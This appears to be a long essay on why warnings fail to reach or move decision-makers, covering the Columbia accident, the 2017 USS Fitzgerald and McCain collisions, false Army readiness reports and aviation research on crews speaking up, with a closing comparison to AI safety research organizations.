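The rules required the Mission Management Team to meet daily, but it met five times in 16 days. On January 21, Ham told the team that the strike was "not really a factor during the flight" because little could be done. She wanted to know whether NASA's reasons for flying after October's foam loss had been good, since the next launch might depend on them. She checked them the same day and emailed her boss that the "rationale was lousy then and still is." She had found the flaw in the reasoning that made foam seem harmless, but she mostly treated it as a problem for the next launch.

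On the night of January 23, a flight director told Columbia's commander and pilot by email that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". Early the next morning, the engineers presented their analysis to the office that gave the mission engineering support. The room was so full that people lined the hallway. The engineers stressed their uncertainty about the location of the strike and about Crater, but concluded that the analysis had not shown a danger to the flight. An hour later the office's manager, Don McCormack, summarized the analysis for the Mission Management Team without the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris, according to the transcript that Spaceflight Now published as part of the Board's account. Ham mostly asked questions to confirm that the damage would mean only repairs after landing. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes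 left out the debris strike.

On the first day, before seeing any analysis, managers decided that the shuttle was safe. They then turned down requests for images, the best means of checking. Managers can fairly say that the engineers also told them the shuttle was safe. On January 27, a manager asked Rocha and several colleagues whether they agreed, and they all did, although most of the engineers still wanted pictures. But the summary barely dealt with the carbon panels, where the fatal damage was. Team members told the Board that they had not pressed harder partly because they feared ridicule from peers and managers.

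The belief that nothing could be done was probably wrong. At the Board's request, NASA studied a rescue and found that crews working around the clock could have readied another shuttle, Atlantis, by February 10. Columbia's astronauts could have made their supplies last until February 15. The Board judged a rescue challenging but feasible, provided that managers knew for certain about the damage before January 22. Page requested images on January 17, and Rocha on the evening of January 21. The study also assumed that military images would be inconclusive and that an astronaut would have to go outside to look, so asking for images promptly could have started a rescue but could not have guaranteed one.

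### Classified images and the people who could not judge them

The military's ability to photograph objects in orbit was partly secret. Hale held a Top Secret clearance and had learned how to request images when he was a flight director. But the Board found that nobody in the flight's operational chain of command had the clearance needed to understand what the images could show. Managers said past images had been poor and the damage would be small. Conte told Rocha that Columbia would probably have to pass over Hawaii to be photographed, but Hawaii was only one of many suitable sites.

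Secrecy does not seem to have blocked the requests themselves. The military started work soon after the calls, and the Board does not report anyone citing security rules as a reason to refuse. Managers canceled the requests because they saw no requirement, expected no benefit and did not want to interrupt the crew's experiments. The Board found no sign that anyone at NASA or its contractors had tried to learn how good the pictures would be or what they would cost.

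Secrecy probably made the mistake easier to make. Managers could see exactly how turning the shuttle toward a camera would disrupt the mission, but had little idea what they would gain from it. The engineers were no better able to tell them. Hale knew more, but the decision was not his, and his clearance alone would not have allowed him to share secret details with Ham.

Secrecy had interfered more directly with images of a damaged shuttle fourteen years earlier. In December 1988, debris from a booster hit Atlantis, leaving 707 marks and knocking off a tile. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm, and the commander, Robert Gibson, thought the shuttle looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. But this was a classified military flight, and Gibson has said the crew had to send the video over an encrypted link so poor that engineers on the ground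 thought the damage was minor. The missing tile had covered a thick aluminum plate, which may have prevented a burn-through.

The Board recommended that NASA arrange for the imagery agency to photograph every shuttle in orbit as standard practice. Engineers would then no longer have to justify each request to a manager who lacked the clearance to judge it.

### What the Board found wrong with NASA

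The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It also found that an informal chain of command had developed outside the official rules. Ham and other managers repeatedly consulted Calvin Schomburg, who was close to them and thought the strike was a maintenance matter. He was an expert on the tiles but not on the carbon panels. The same managers spent at least as much effort checking whether engineers had followed the proper channels as asking why anyone wanted images.

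NASA had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Board found that this was not true in practice. Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam and said almost nothing. Their offices got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check, since each program decided how much safety support to buy. One official in Houston held safety roles for the space center, the shuttle program and headquarters at once, so he was expected to assess his own work independently.

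Outsiders had warned NASA for years that its safety staff lacked independence. In 1986 the Rogers Commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency, but NASA created the office without that authority. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized how safety work was funded, but NASA never centralized the funding. A 1999 review found that safety staff were still not independent enough and that the shuttle program was using past success to justify more risk.

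The Board concluded that three habits from before Challenger had returned by 2003: too little concern about unexpected performance, a silent safety program and schedule pressure. It did not think that NASA had run the shuttle exactly as it did then. Managers had also reversed the burden of proof again, requiring engineers to show that Columbia was in danger.

The Debris Assessment Team never put its request to the managers who turned it down. In that respect its engineers were worse off than Thiokol's in 1986, who had argued their case to NASA's booster managers for hours. NASA's quick decision to inspect Atlantis in 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, suggests that the agency was more alert for a while and then became less so.

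### Independent authority and formal dissent

The Board's main remedy was an independent technical authority that would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board cited the Navy's submarine and reactor programs as models. It also wanted headquarters to control and pay for the shuttle's safety staff.

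In October 2002, an independent authority with these powers could have listed the foam loss as an anomaly and delayed the next launch. It is less clear that it would have saved the request for images, which failed within a few hours because of a misunderstanding about who was asking.

NASA adopted a modified version, in which technical authority runs from the administrator through senior engineering, safety and medical officials to staff whose funding does not come from the programs they check. NASA also created a formal dissent procedure. An employee who disagrees with a decision can ask the next level of management to review it, with both sides' positions in writing, and can appeal as far as the administrator. This would have given Rocha a legitimate way past his superiors, though he would still have had to choose to use it. NASA already had an anonymous safety reporting system in 2003,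 but the Board found that people still had trouble getting dissenting views heard.

A real test came in June 2006, when O'Connor and NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until the agency had fixed another area of foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overruled them, partly because the crew could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Unlike Ham, he knew what he was overruling. Discovery landed safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, any more than earlier landings had proved that foam was harmless.

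More recent evidence is mixed. After thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024, NASA staff disagreed about whether its two astronauts could safely return in it, and the agency chose to bring the capsule back empty. NASA's investigation, released in February 2026, put the flight in the agency's most serious category of mishap and criticized leadership and culture as well as hardware. It reported that arguments over the crew's return had become unprofessional. Those who argued for caution prevailed, but the formal procedures had not made it easy to disagree.

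## The USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collisions, 2017

Two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in Asian waters in the summer of 2017, nine weeks apart, and 17 sailors died. Both destroyers were based in Japan and belonged to the Seventh Fleet, which covers the western Pacific. Auditors and several admirals had warned the Navy's leaders for years that the fleet's crews were too small, too tired and undertrained. After Challenger, by contrast, the senior NASA officials who approved the launch could say that nobody had told them of the engineers' objections.

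### What happened on each bridge

In the early hours of June 17, USS Fitzgerald was crossing a busy shipping lane near Japan. The captain was not on the bridge, and the officer of the deck was running the ship. According to the US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), she expected to pass 1,500 yards ahead of an approaching merchant ship and held course. A junior officer then saw the container ship ACX Crystal, closer than expected, and recommended slowing down. The officer of the deck ordered a right turn, changed her mind, and called for full speed and a hard left turn. The officer who should have relayed her orders froze, and another sailor moved the controls about 30 seconds before the collision, which killed seven sailors. Nobody in the combat information center, where radar operators track nearby traffic, had noticed the Crystal.

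USS John S. McCain was approaching the Singapore Strait before dawn on August 21. The captain's deputy and the navigator had recommended posting a special team for confined waters at 5 a.m., when the ship would enter the traffic lanes. The captain put this off until 6 a.m. to let the crew sleep, and stayed on the bridge himself. When he saw the helmsman struggling, he ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles. The sailors accidentally moved the steering to the second console as well, and unlinked the two throttles. The helmsman announced that he had lost steering, although it was working the whole time. In the next few minutes, control of the rudder shifted between stations four times, and an order to slow down affected only the left propeller, which swung the ship further left into the path of the tanker Alnic MC. The collision killed ten sailors.

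Three of the people on McCain's bridge were on loan from the cruiser Antietam. McCain's records listed two of them as qualified from the day they came aboard, although neither had requalified on McCain's equipment.

The Navy's own investigators called the Fitzgerald collision avoidable and blamed mistakes by the crew and its leaders (USNI News, *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report*, 2017). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, largely agreed about Fitzgerald. It found that the bridge team had failed to give way early enough and listed the Navy's ineffective oversight only as a contributing factor. For McCain, however, the NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, because it had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures for operating the bridge.

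### A fleet without time to train

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, had begun measuring the strain on the Navy before the accidents. In *Navy Readiness*, GAO's testimony to the Senate a month after the McCain collision, Pendleton (2017) reported that the Navy had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277 but still kept about 100 deployed. Ships based in Japan did much of the extra work. Cruisers and destroyers based in the United States were scheduled to spend 26 percent of their time training, while those based in Japan were scheduled only for deployment and maintenance, with no time set aside for training. Navy staff called this approach "train on the margins".

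Crews earn certifications by passing exercises in areas such as seamanship or air warfare. In January 2015, 7 percent of the certifications for Japan-based cruisers and destroyers had expired. By June 2017, 37 percent had expired, more than two-thirds of them at least five months earlier. CNN (2017), citing GAO's data, reported that eight of the eleven ships had expired seamanship certifications. The Comprehensive Review similarly reports that completed certifications fell from 93 percent in 2014 to 62 percent in 2016. Over roughly the same period, the average time the Seventh Fleet's cruisers and destroyers spent at sea rose from 116 to 162 days a year.

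The Navy had also cut crews in the early 2000s to save money, without analysis to support the cuts, and later reversed only some of them. A 2014 Navy study found that sailors were on duty 108 hours a week, when the plan was 81. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reported that Fitzgerald sailed with about 270 sailors when the Navy's standard called for 303. Across the Navy, 107 of 169 maintenance periods for cruisers, destroyers and similar ships overran between 2011 and 2016. In Japan, the fleet moved, shortened or canceled 10 of 18 planned maintenance periods in fiscal year 2016 and 6 of 16 the next year.

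The certification figures are a better measure of lost training time than of a ship's collision risk. Fitzgerald and McCain both held current navigation certifications, as did the two other ships that had serious accidents in the region that year. The navigation exercises did not test whether the bridge and the radar room could work together in heavy traffic. When assessors examined Fitzgerald in February 2017, they noted poor communication beside most of the exercises but left the pattern out of their summary. Anyone who read only the summary would have missed one of the main problems on the night of the collision. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Because of it, even certifications that had not expired were weak evidence of a safe crew.

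### How an exception became routine

A ship with an expired certification was supposed to be rare. When it happened, the captain had to write a risk assessment mitigation plan, explaining why the crew could not recertify, what the danger was, how the ship would reduce it in the meantime and when the crew would complete the certification. Headquarters would then decide whether the ship should sail. By 2017 nearly every ship based in Japan was operating under at least one of these plans. The Comprehensive Review describes a process that worked roughly like this:

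1. A mission or an overrunning repair took the time set aside for training, and a certification expired.
2. The captain filed a plan that gave lack of training time as the cause and a later training date as the remedy.
3. Headquarters accepted the plan and continued to treat the ship as available.
4. The ship sailed and usually came back safely, which made the decision look sound.
5. Another mission took up the new training date.

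If a crew had not practiced handling a steering failure, scheduling training for a later month made it no safer on its next voyage. NASA's engineers had at least tested damaged O-rings before accepting them, whereas the Navy's paperwork mostly recorded that a certification had lapsed.

The plans also gave captains a way to speak up, since in each one a captain told headquarters in writing that the ship was not fully ready. But when almost every captain has filed one, headquarters can no longer use the plans to decide which ship to keep in port.

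Each commander had reasons to accept the next mission. Captains worked in a "can-do" culture and believed that crews who spent a lot of time at sea must be proficient. Refusing a mission would have made a captain stand out immediately, and accepting it would probably have had no bad consequences. Staff at the Seventh Fleet had requests from several sources, all labeled as priorities, and a plan on file for each expired certification. They had held no scheduling conference since November 2016 and generally did not ask for additional ships. The same command had to balance the demand for missions against the time crews needed to train, and no independent body checked the certifications.

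A risk too small for a captain to notice on any one voyage can be large across a fleet. Suppose, hypothetically, that an undertrained crew has a 1 in 200 chance of a serious collision on each voyage. A captain who makes ten such voyages has a 95 percent chance of avoiding one, and may reasonably conclude that the crew is coping. If eleven ships each make ten such voyages, the chance of at least one collision is about 42 percent. Someone above the captains needed to add up the risk, and the reviewers found that higher headquarters had not done so.

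### Who warned the Navy, and how it answered

Much of what the public knows about the earlier warnings comes from GAO and from *Years of Warnings, Then Death and Disaster*, a ProPublica investigation (Faturechi, Rose and Miller, 2019).

| When | Who warned | How | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | A Navy panel under Vice Admiral Phillip Balisle | Internal report that cost-cutting had reduced readiness | The Navy restored some sailors and training |
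| January 2013 | Vice Admiral Thomas Copeman, responsible for the readiness of surface ships | Speech at a Navy symposium | Angry calls from leaders' aides, and later a request to retire early |
| 2013 onward | Copeman | Two memos to senior leaders | Copeman saw no change |
| May 2015 | GAO | Public report | The Defense Department agreed with the recommendations but accepted the risk |
| 2015–17 | Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, commander of the Seventh Fleet | Repeated requests to superiors for sailors, ships and training time | No relief |

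One of Copeman's memos warned that the same equipment worked in dozens of different ways on different ships, which confused sailors who moved between them. Copeman persuaded a four-star admiral to sign it and send it to the Navy's upper ranks. Four years later, sailors on loan from Antietam were standing on McCain's bridge when the crew lost track of which console controlled the steering. Admiral Jonathan Greenert, who led the Navy when Copeman wrote the memos, told ProPublica that both had contributed to reforms. He denied that Copeman had lost his job because of his criticism, and said the timing of his replacement depended on when the best successor was available. Copeman still believed that other admirals had "taken notice." Copeman was a three-star admiral, while researchers have mostly asked why junior officers keep quiet.

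These warnings failed at the last of the four steps. They reached leaders with authority, who left the pace of operations much as it was. Their reasons included regional commanders' demand for more ships in the western Pacific and Congress's $9 billion cut to the Navy's 2013 budget. Copeman also recalled the Navy secretary, Ray Mabus, saying that the service could catch up on readiness in a year or two but not on ships. The Maritime Executive's *GAO Criticizes US Navy Training Policies* quotes the Defense Department's 2015 reply to GAO that the Navy was "well aware of the risk" of basing ships overseas and had accepted it to provide more presence.

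The Navy's leaders had knowingly accepted this risk. Military leaders sometimes have to do that, so the reply isn't unreasonable in itself. But GAO had also recommended that the Navy assess how large the risk was. The department agreed, yet by August 2017 the Navy still hadn't done so, although it had based more ships overseas in the meantime. New schedules with time for training were still under review. The department had carried out one of the 14 recommendations in GAO's recent reports on readiness, although three were only a week old.

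### Two reviews of the same failure

Admiral Philip Davidson, who was responsible for preparing the Navy's forces, led the 60-day Comprehensive Review, which is dated October 26, 2017. Most of its recommendations have deadlines and a named office in charge. Reviewers told the Navy to cancel every existing mitigation plan, reassess each Japan-based ship, set up a separate command in Japan to train and certify crews, and start collecting reports of near misses.

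The Strategic Readiness Review followed in December. Richard Spencer, who had become Navy secretary that year, commissioned it from a group that included retired admirals, junior officers and outside experts but no serving admirals. According to Defense News' *New SECNAV report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions* (2017), the review covered the Navy's problems more broadly than Davidson's team, which had concentrated on the tactical causes of the collisions. Its four recommendations were to make readiness a priority again, match the supply of ships to demand, clarify who commands what, and become "a true learning organization", all of which are much harder to verify than the cancellation of a waiver.

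The two reviews also differ on what leaders knew. The Comprehensive Review refers to an "unrecognized accumulation of risk". The Strategic Readiness Review concluded that leaders had gradually accepted greater risk and relaxed standards to meet operational and financial demands. Spencer repeated that finding in testimony to Congress, US Navy (2018). The Strategic Readiness Review's account fits the 2015 reply to GAO better. Both accounts could be partly true, since leaders could have known that the fleet was under strain without knowing how many certifications a particular destroyer had lost.

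The National Interest's *Who Watches the Watchers in the U.S. Navy?* objects that the Strategic Readiness Review's abstract language excused those leaders. The Review used the phrase "normalization of deviation", adapted from Vaughan. The objection has some merit. Normalization explains why a captain or a staff officer stopped noticing the danger, but it poorly describes someone who received a written warning and decided to carry on.

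The Comprehensive Review also told all sailors, including the most junior, to speak out if they saw a dangerous situation. In November 2017, officers at a meeting in San Diego asked Davidson whether captains could really refuse to sail if their ships were not ready. An admiral who was there told ProPublica that Davidson angrily replied that if they could not do the mission with the resources they had, "then we'll find someone who will." Davidson's spokesman later said Davidson meant that the Navy would send a different ship, and that nobody would lose a job for responsibly raising a safety concern. But more than a year after the meeting, the second in command of one ship said that he and some colleagues still hesitated to speak up because Davidson's words were "always in our head".

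### Who took the blame

MarineLink reported that the commander of the Pacific Fleet dismissed Aucoin days after the McCain collision, though he was due to step down the following month. The Navy also pushed out Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden, who, like Aucoin, had warned that the Seventh Fleet was vulnerable. Both men held senior responsibility for the ships, so their removals don't show that the Navy punished them for their warnings. But an officer who complains and then carries out the mission can still lose the job when it goes wrong.

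The Navy prosecuted officers from Fitzgerald, but the cases collapsed. A military judge found that Admiral John Richardson, Greenert's successor as head of the Navy, had exercised unlawful command influence, which means using rank to interfere with military justice. Defense lawyers told ProPublica that Richardson had gone after individuals to distract from failings across the fleet. The Navy censured Fitzgerald's captain and another officer but let both retire, according to Stars and Stripes' *National Transportation Safety Board report echoes Navy's findings on Fitzgerald collision*.

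The dispute over McCain was partly about equipment. The Navy had blamed the crew, while ProPublica's *Disaster in the Pacific* series blamed the touch-screen steering system. The Strategic Readiness Review took a broader view, calling individual accountability "insufficient and hollow" unless the institution also answers for the underlying causes (quoted in The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases High Level Readiness Review*).

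The captains made some of the important decisions. McCain's captain turned down good advice from his deputy and navigator, and the Navy counted that among the causes. But he couldn't make up for the months of training his crew had missed, and punishing him would not get the next crew trained.

### The reforms by 2019

In February 2019 Admiral Bill Moran, the Navy's second in command, told ProPublica that the Navy had begun work on 91 of 103 reforms and completed none. By August the Navy said it had implemented more than 100 recommendations, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019). The US Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019), which tracked 117 recommendations from the two reviews and other reports, still described the work as "far from complete".

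Some of the Navy's reforms amounted to little in practice. The Navy had promised to track how much time officers spent on watch, and gave them notebooks to fill in by hand. One officer said that near-miss reports were Word documents that a senior commander read one at a time, and that nobody analyzed them together. Moran said that if this was true, it was a fair criticism.

Other changes were more substantial. The Navy canceled the old certification waivers and set up the new command in Japan. Moran said that ships there, which had been sailing with well under 90 percent of their crews, were now fully crewed. But when Pendleton visited the Seventh Fleet in the fall of 2018, sailors told him they were still working 100-hour weeks. Several said the Navy was shuffling people between ships to make crews look complete.

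At a Senate hearing in February 2019, Davidson defended the Navy by noting that the vast majority of its ships were not crashing. NASA's managers had reasoned similarly about foam. The Navy was also still granting some waivers. One ship's second in command, speaking anonymously and only about his own ship, told ProPublica that headquarters now routinely granted them for missing sailors instead of missing certifications. When reporters put claims like his to Admiral Moran, he said he had no reason to doubt them.

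## What research finds about speaking up to superiors in the military and aviation

The Navy captains in Japan at least told headquarters in writing that their crews' certifications had expired. Army officers with too little time to train often reported training that had not taken place. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, describe how such false reports became routine. Both were Army veterans working at the US Army War College, which educates senior officers.

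### False reports that fool nobody

The officers could not have done everything the Army asked of them. A 2002 War College study found that headquarters required 297 days of training of company commanders, who typically lead one or two hundred soldiers, but only 256 days were available. In 2012, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found that companies could not complete all their mandatory tasks at any of them.

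Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers, from captains at Fort Benning and Fort Lee to former brigade commanders. Many at first denied ever filing a false report, but after about 20 minutes they usually started to describe how they did it. One captain said that a nine-man squad would send its smartest soldier to take an online course nine times so everyone had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he believed they would all break down if anyone ordered him to move them.

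The people who received these reports mostly knew that they were unreliable. When Wong and Gerras asked a staff officer at the Pentagon whether units sent in inaccurate data, he replied, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there." But if every unit claims 100 percent, headquarters still can't tell which ones have trained.

Some officers went along because a commander who truthfully reported 85 percent would have stood out among colleagues who all claimed 100, at a time when the Army was shrinking and officers were competing to stay in. One officer, describing how peers treated someone who told the truth, said, "We're all kind of vultures." Other officers no longer saw a moral choice. Wong and Gerras call this ethical fading, and they think it happens partly because the Army asks officers to sign for so many unimportant things. It resembles normalization of deviance, but the standard that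 officers relax is honesty.

Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample, so their work can't show what share of officers lie or how often. But people who sent the reports and people who received them gave matching accounts, and a 1970 War College study had also found inaccurate reporting throughout the Army. Most of the examples concern trivial paperwork, but one captain falsified a brain-injury report by misstating how far a lieutenant had stood from a bomb, because he feared that doctors would evacuate the lieutenant and leave the platoon without a leader.

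Wong and Gerras recommend cutting the number of requirements and checking minor ones by sampling or audit instead of by signature. They also want senior leaders to accept honest reports of 85 percent compliance.

### Fear, futility and other reasons for silence

An officer who files a false certificate may fear the consequences of honesty, or may think nobody will use the report. Research on airline crews separates these two motives more clearly. For *Silence that may kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew at a European airline about times when they could have spoken up about safety. Respondents said they had stayed silent in half of those situations.

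The average hides large differences between jobs. According to a blog post that reproduces the study's tables, *Speaking Up?* (2017), captains said they spoke up 87 percent of the time and flight attendants 58 percent. First officers, who sit beside the captain and share the flying, managed only 31 percent, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, 28 percent. Bienefeld and Grote also asked people to recall one occasion when they had kept quiet and to give their reasons, of which they could name several:

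| Reason for silence | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Belief that speaking up was futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
| Conflict between efficiency and safety | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |

Flight attendants feared punishment more than anyone else but spoke up almost twice as often as first officers. This suggests that fear alone is a poor explanation of who stays silent, though fear may still discourage people from speaking up, since the jobs differ in many other ways.

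A remedy for one motive may do nothing for the other. People who fear punishment need legal protection, anonymity or a way to report to someone other than the boss, while those who think speaking up is pointless need evidence that warnings are acted on, or at least answered. Only 23 percent of first officers mentioned punishment, so even a perfect guarantee against it would have left at least 77 percent of them with the same reasons to stay silent. Neither remedy does much for the 43 percent who worried about their relationship with the captain. It might help them more if challenging the captain became an ordinary part of the job, so that nobody could take it personally.

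Wong and Gerras also heard both motives from officers. The officer who talked about vultures was describing fear. The captain with the unreliable vehicles said his report "carried no weight", and another officer did not know what happened to the hundreds of incident summaries he had sent up the chain.

These figures come from one airline and depend on what people remembered. They may also have found it easier to tell a researcher that speaking up was pointless than to admit they were afraid.

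### What military law does about punishment

The main legal protection for US service members who fear speaking up is 10 U.S.C. 1034. It forbids reprisal, meaning punishment for reporting wrongdoing or danger to certain recipients, including members of Congress and inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing and receive complaints from staff. It also forbids anyone to stop a service member from lawfully contacting those recipients.

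The Pentagon inspector general's headline figures do not show how often reprisal complaints succeed. DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) counts 15 investigations finished between October 2025 and March 2026, but that total combines reprisal cases with misconduct by senior officials and restrictions on service members. Calculating a success rate would require the numbers of reprisal complaints filed, investigated and upheld.

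In another reporting period, DoD OIG completed 15 investigations of these kinds itself and oversaw 152 by the inspectors general of the military services and defense agencies. Offices inside those services and agencies therefore conducted about nine in ten of the investigations, which may not reassure an officer who distrusts the chain of command.

Outside reviewers have criticized the system for years. In *Letter to Pentagon Watchdog To Address Internal Misconduct*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), which campaigns for whistleblowers, cites a 2012 GAO report that found reprisal investigations neither prompt nor thorough enough. Smithberger later told Congress, in *Testimony of POGO's Mandy Smithberger on Oversight of Department of Defense*, that another GAO report had raised serious concerns. She added that whistleblowers inside the inspector general's office had described pressure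 to fill gaps in old case files that GAO wanted to see.

Recent cases show that rank doesn't remove the risk. In December 2025 the DoD OIG (2026) completed an investigation into allegations that a colonel and a civilian employee had relieved an Army Reserve colonel of duties at a War College seminar for contacting members of Congress. In August 2026 the Army stopped accepting anonymous complaints of harassment and discrimination and made it easier for commanders to dismiss complaints, Nieberg (2026) reported in *Army ends anonymous reporting for harassment complaints*. That change doesn't cover technical safety warnings, but it removes one of the few protections that work before anyone is punished.

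Even a well-run reprisal system deals only with retaliation against people who report problems. An investigator can establish that a commander wrongly removed an engineer while the hazard the engineer reported remains unfixed.

### How first officers challenge captains

People speaking up to a superior can raise a concern so gently that the superior misses it. In a study of how pilots phrase requests, Fischer found that captains were more likely than first officers to specify what the other pilot should do. When first officers talked about their own next action, 57 percent of their messages checked that the captain agreed. Captains almost never asked permission, and in 91 percent of such messages they announced what they were going to do.

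The cockpit recordings that Noort and colleagues analyzed contain many examples. Before TWA flight 514 crashed in 1974, the first officer said he hated "the altitude jumping around" and watching it gave him a headache. The plane was flying too low, but the captain was trying to see the ground and did not acknowledge him. On Surinam Airways flight 764, the first officer told the captain that he looked too high for the runway, and the captain answered that it was okay now.

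Noort and colleagues counted remarks like these as speaking up, but a pilot filling in a survey might well remember the same remark as a time he failed to say what he thought. This could explain part of the gap between the surveys and the recordings, in which somebody almost always spoke up.

A captain can also silence a first officer before any hazard appears. Psych Safety's *Present but Useless* discusses Northwest Airlink flight 5719, on which the captain humiliated his first officer before takeoff. The first officer then kept quiet when he should have challenged the captain.

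In the recordings, junior crew spoke up less in the accidents where people listened badly. The effect was small, accounting for about 4.5 percent of the variation. A comparison between accidents also can't show whether the bad listening came first. Crews repeatedly ignored or rejected warnings in 33 accidents, but in 82 others, every response that the researchers could code was favorable. The co-pilot of one US Air Force plane pointed out a lot of birds and the captain agreed, but the warning came too late for the crew to avoid them.

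### Crew resource management

Airlines began to introduce crew resource management, or CRM, in the early 1980s, after accidents in which crews had failed to share or use what they knew. It trains junior crew to voice concerns clearly and captains to invite and use them. One version, described in *Speaking Up?*, gives the first officer a script with four steps:

1. Tell the captain that you are concerned.
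2. If nothing changes, say that you are uncomfortable.
3. Then say that the situation is unsafe.
4. If the captain still doesn't respond, take control of the aircraft.

The training also tried to change what counts as a strong captain. Trainers described captains who resented correction as having "insecure authority". A secure captain was one who told the crew at the start of a flight to point out any mistakes.

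It is harder to show that CRM changed what crews do. Noort and colleagues compared accidents before and after 1981 and found that listening had improved but, contrary to their prediction, crews spoke up less. They suggest that crews who get a proper answer the first time have less need to repeat themselves. The sample also leaves out flights that landed safely, so successful training could distort it. Both explanations are plausible, but accident recordings alone can't confirm either.

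Airlines adopted CRM at different times, so 1981 is only a rough dividing line. The paper's statistics for the improvement in listening are also inconsistent, because the test value is too small for the reported significance level. That may be a misprint, but it makes the decline in speaking up the more reliable result. Both changes appeared only among airlines from countries that score low on power distance, a measure of how readily people accept inequality of rank.

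Newer research has mostly measured attitudes. In *Optimizing Risk Mitigation with Advanced Interpersonal Skills Training*, Perkins (2024) used data from 1,600 experienced pilots at a large US airline. Pilots rated interpersonal skills as more important after a lecture-based course, and the effect was strongest among women and non-White men. In interviews, Perkins heard about first officers who did the bare minimum when captains made them feel unwelcome. The course may have made the pilots better colleagues, but the change in survey answers doesn't establish that it led anyone to challenge a captain.

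CRM has probably helped, if only by giving first officers permission to speak up and words to do it with. But in Bienefeld and Grote's survey, about three decades after the training began, first officers still reported staying silent more than two-thirds of the time. According to an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, the approach depends on pilots speaking up and becomes "little more than hopeful rhetoric" when they don't.

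### What leaders can do, and where their influence stops

Psychological safety depends heavily on the leader. Noort and colleagues review simulations in which juniors spoke up more when leaders encouraged them or used inclusive language. They also cite meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, showing that psychological effects found in controlled settings can shrink or reverse in the field. Saying "we" in an hour-long simulation may not have the same effect as saying it to people whose promotions the leader has controlled for years.

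*Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems* (2020) tested these ideas on 1,490 members of a European airline's crews. An aircraft carries two teams, one in the cockpit and one in the cabin. Within a team, leaders who welcomed input made people feel safer, as did having higher status, and people who felt safer spoke up more.

The result was different for pursers, who have to carry concerns from the cabin to the cockpit. They were more likely to speak up to the cockpit when they felt psychologically safe within their own team. Psychological safety between the two teams had no effect, and neither did an inclusive leader. The study relied on people's perceptions, so it can't prove that a supportive team causes anyone to speak up elsewhere. But if the finding is right, a manager who wants to hear from another department's staff may achieve more by making sure that their own boss supports them than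 by being friendly to them.

### When hierarchy helps

Hierarchy also has advantages in dangerous work. In *Hierarchical cultural values predict success and fatality in high-stakes teams* (2015), Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky tested whether hierarchy helps or harms teams, using records of 30,625 Himalayan climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 expeditions. According to Trahtemberg's (2021) summary, teams from more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit but also had more climbers die.

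The researchers accounted for environmental conditions, attitudes to risk and other differences between countries and expeditions. INSEAD, a business school, notes that the pattern held for groups but not for solo climbers, which suggests it arose from how people worked together. In a separate experiment, expert climbers from 27 countries expected a hierarchical team to coordinate better but have less psychological safety.

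The expedition records don't contain what anyone said on the mountain, so the researchers could only infer that climbers stayed silent. A country's values are also an imperfect guide to how one team behaved. Anicich told DW (2015) that the researchers had no reliable data on which expeditions were commercial. He thought that paying clients, who often don't know one another, might have a greater need for a strong leader but might also defer to one too much.

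The officers who spoke to Wong and Gerras gave a more direct example of hierarchy working well. Although people in the same organization invented training records, the officers said soldiers reported quickly and accurately when a unit met the enemy or had to evacuate a casualty, because they knew what the report was for. Soldiers in that position didn't have to wonder whether the problem was serious enough to bother a superior, since the procedure already specified what to report and to whom.

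In Afghanistan and Iraq, every contact with the enemy required extra paperwork, a "storyboard" of PowerPoint slides about the event. One senior officer said that some people stopped reporting contact because they considered the storyboard useless and didn't want the trouble of making one.

An organization can probably keep its hierarchy and still get fast warnings about hazards it has defined in advance. Writing a warning procedure for a hazard nobody has seen before is much harder, and the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had no such procedure to cite.

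### From cockpits to research organizations

A cockpit is an unusually favorable place to speak up. The captain shares the danger, and the first officer can often point to an instrument that shows the plane is too low or too slow. An AI safety researcher usually has less definite evidence, and the director who rejects it faces no greater danger than anyone else. The two may also disagree for months without anything happening to settle who is right.

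The last step of the CRM script, in which a first officer can take over the controls, would be the hardest to copy. A researcher who has said "this is unsafe" three times can usually only go to someone else. Airline crews often form for a single trip, whereas a researcher may answer to the same manager for years, which could build trust or worsen the fear of damaging the relationship.

For these reasons, the percentages from aviation can't predict how often researchers would stay silent. The finding about pursers may be more useful, because researchers often have to persuade people outside their own team. First officers may be a better comparison than flight attendants, since they are highly trained and work close to the person who decides. If so, a research program that protected its staff from punishment but never answered their concerns would be addressing the less common problem.

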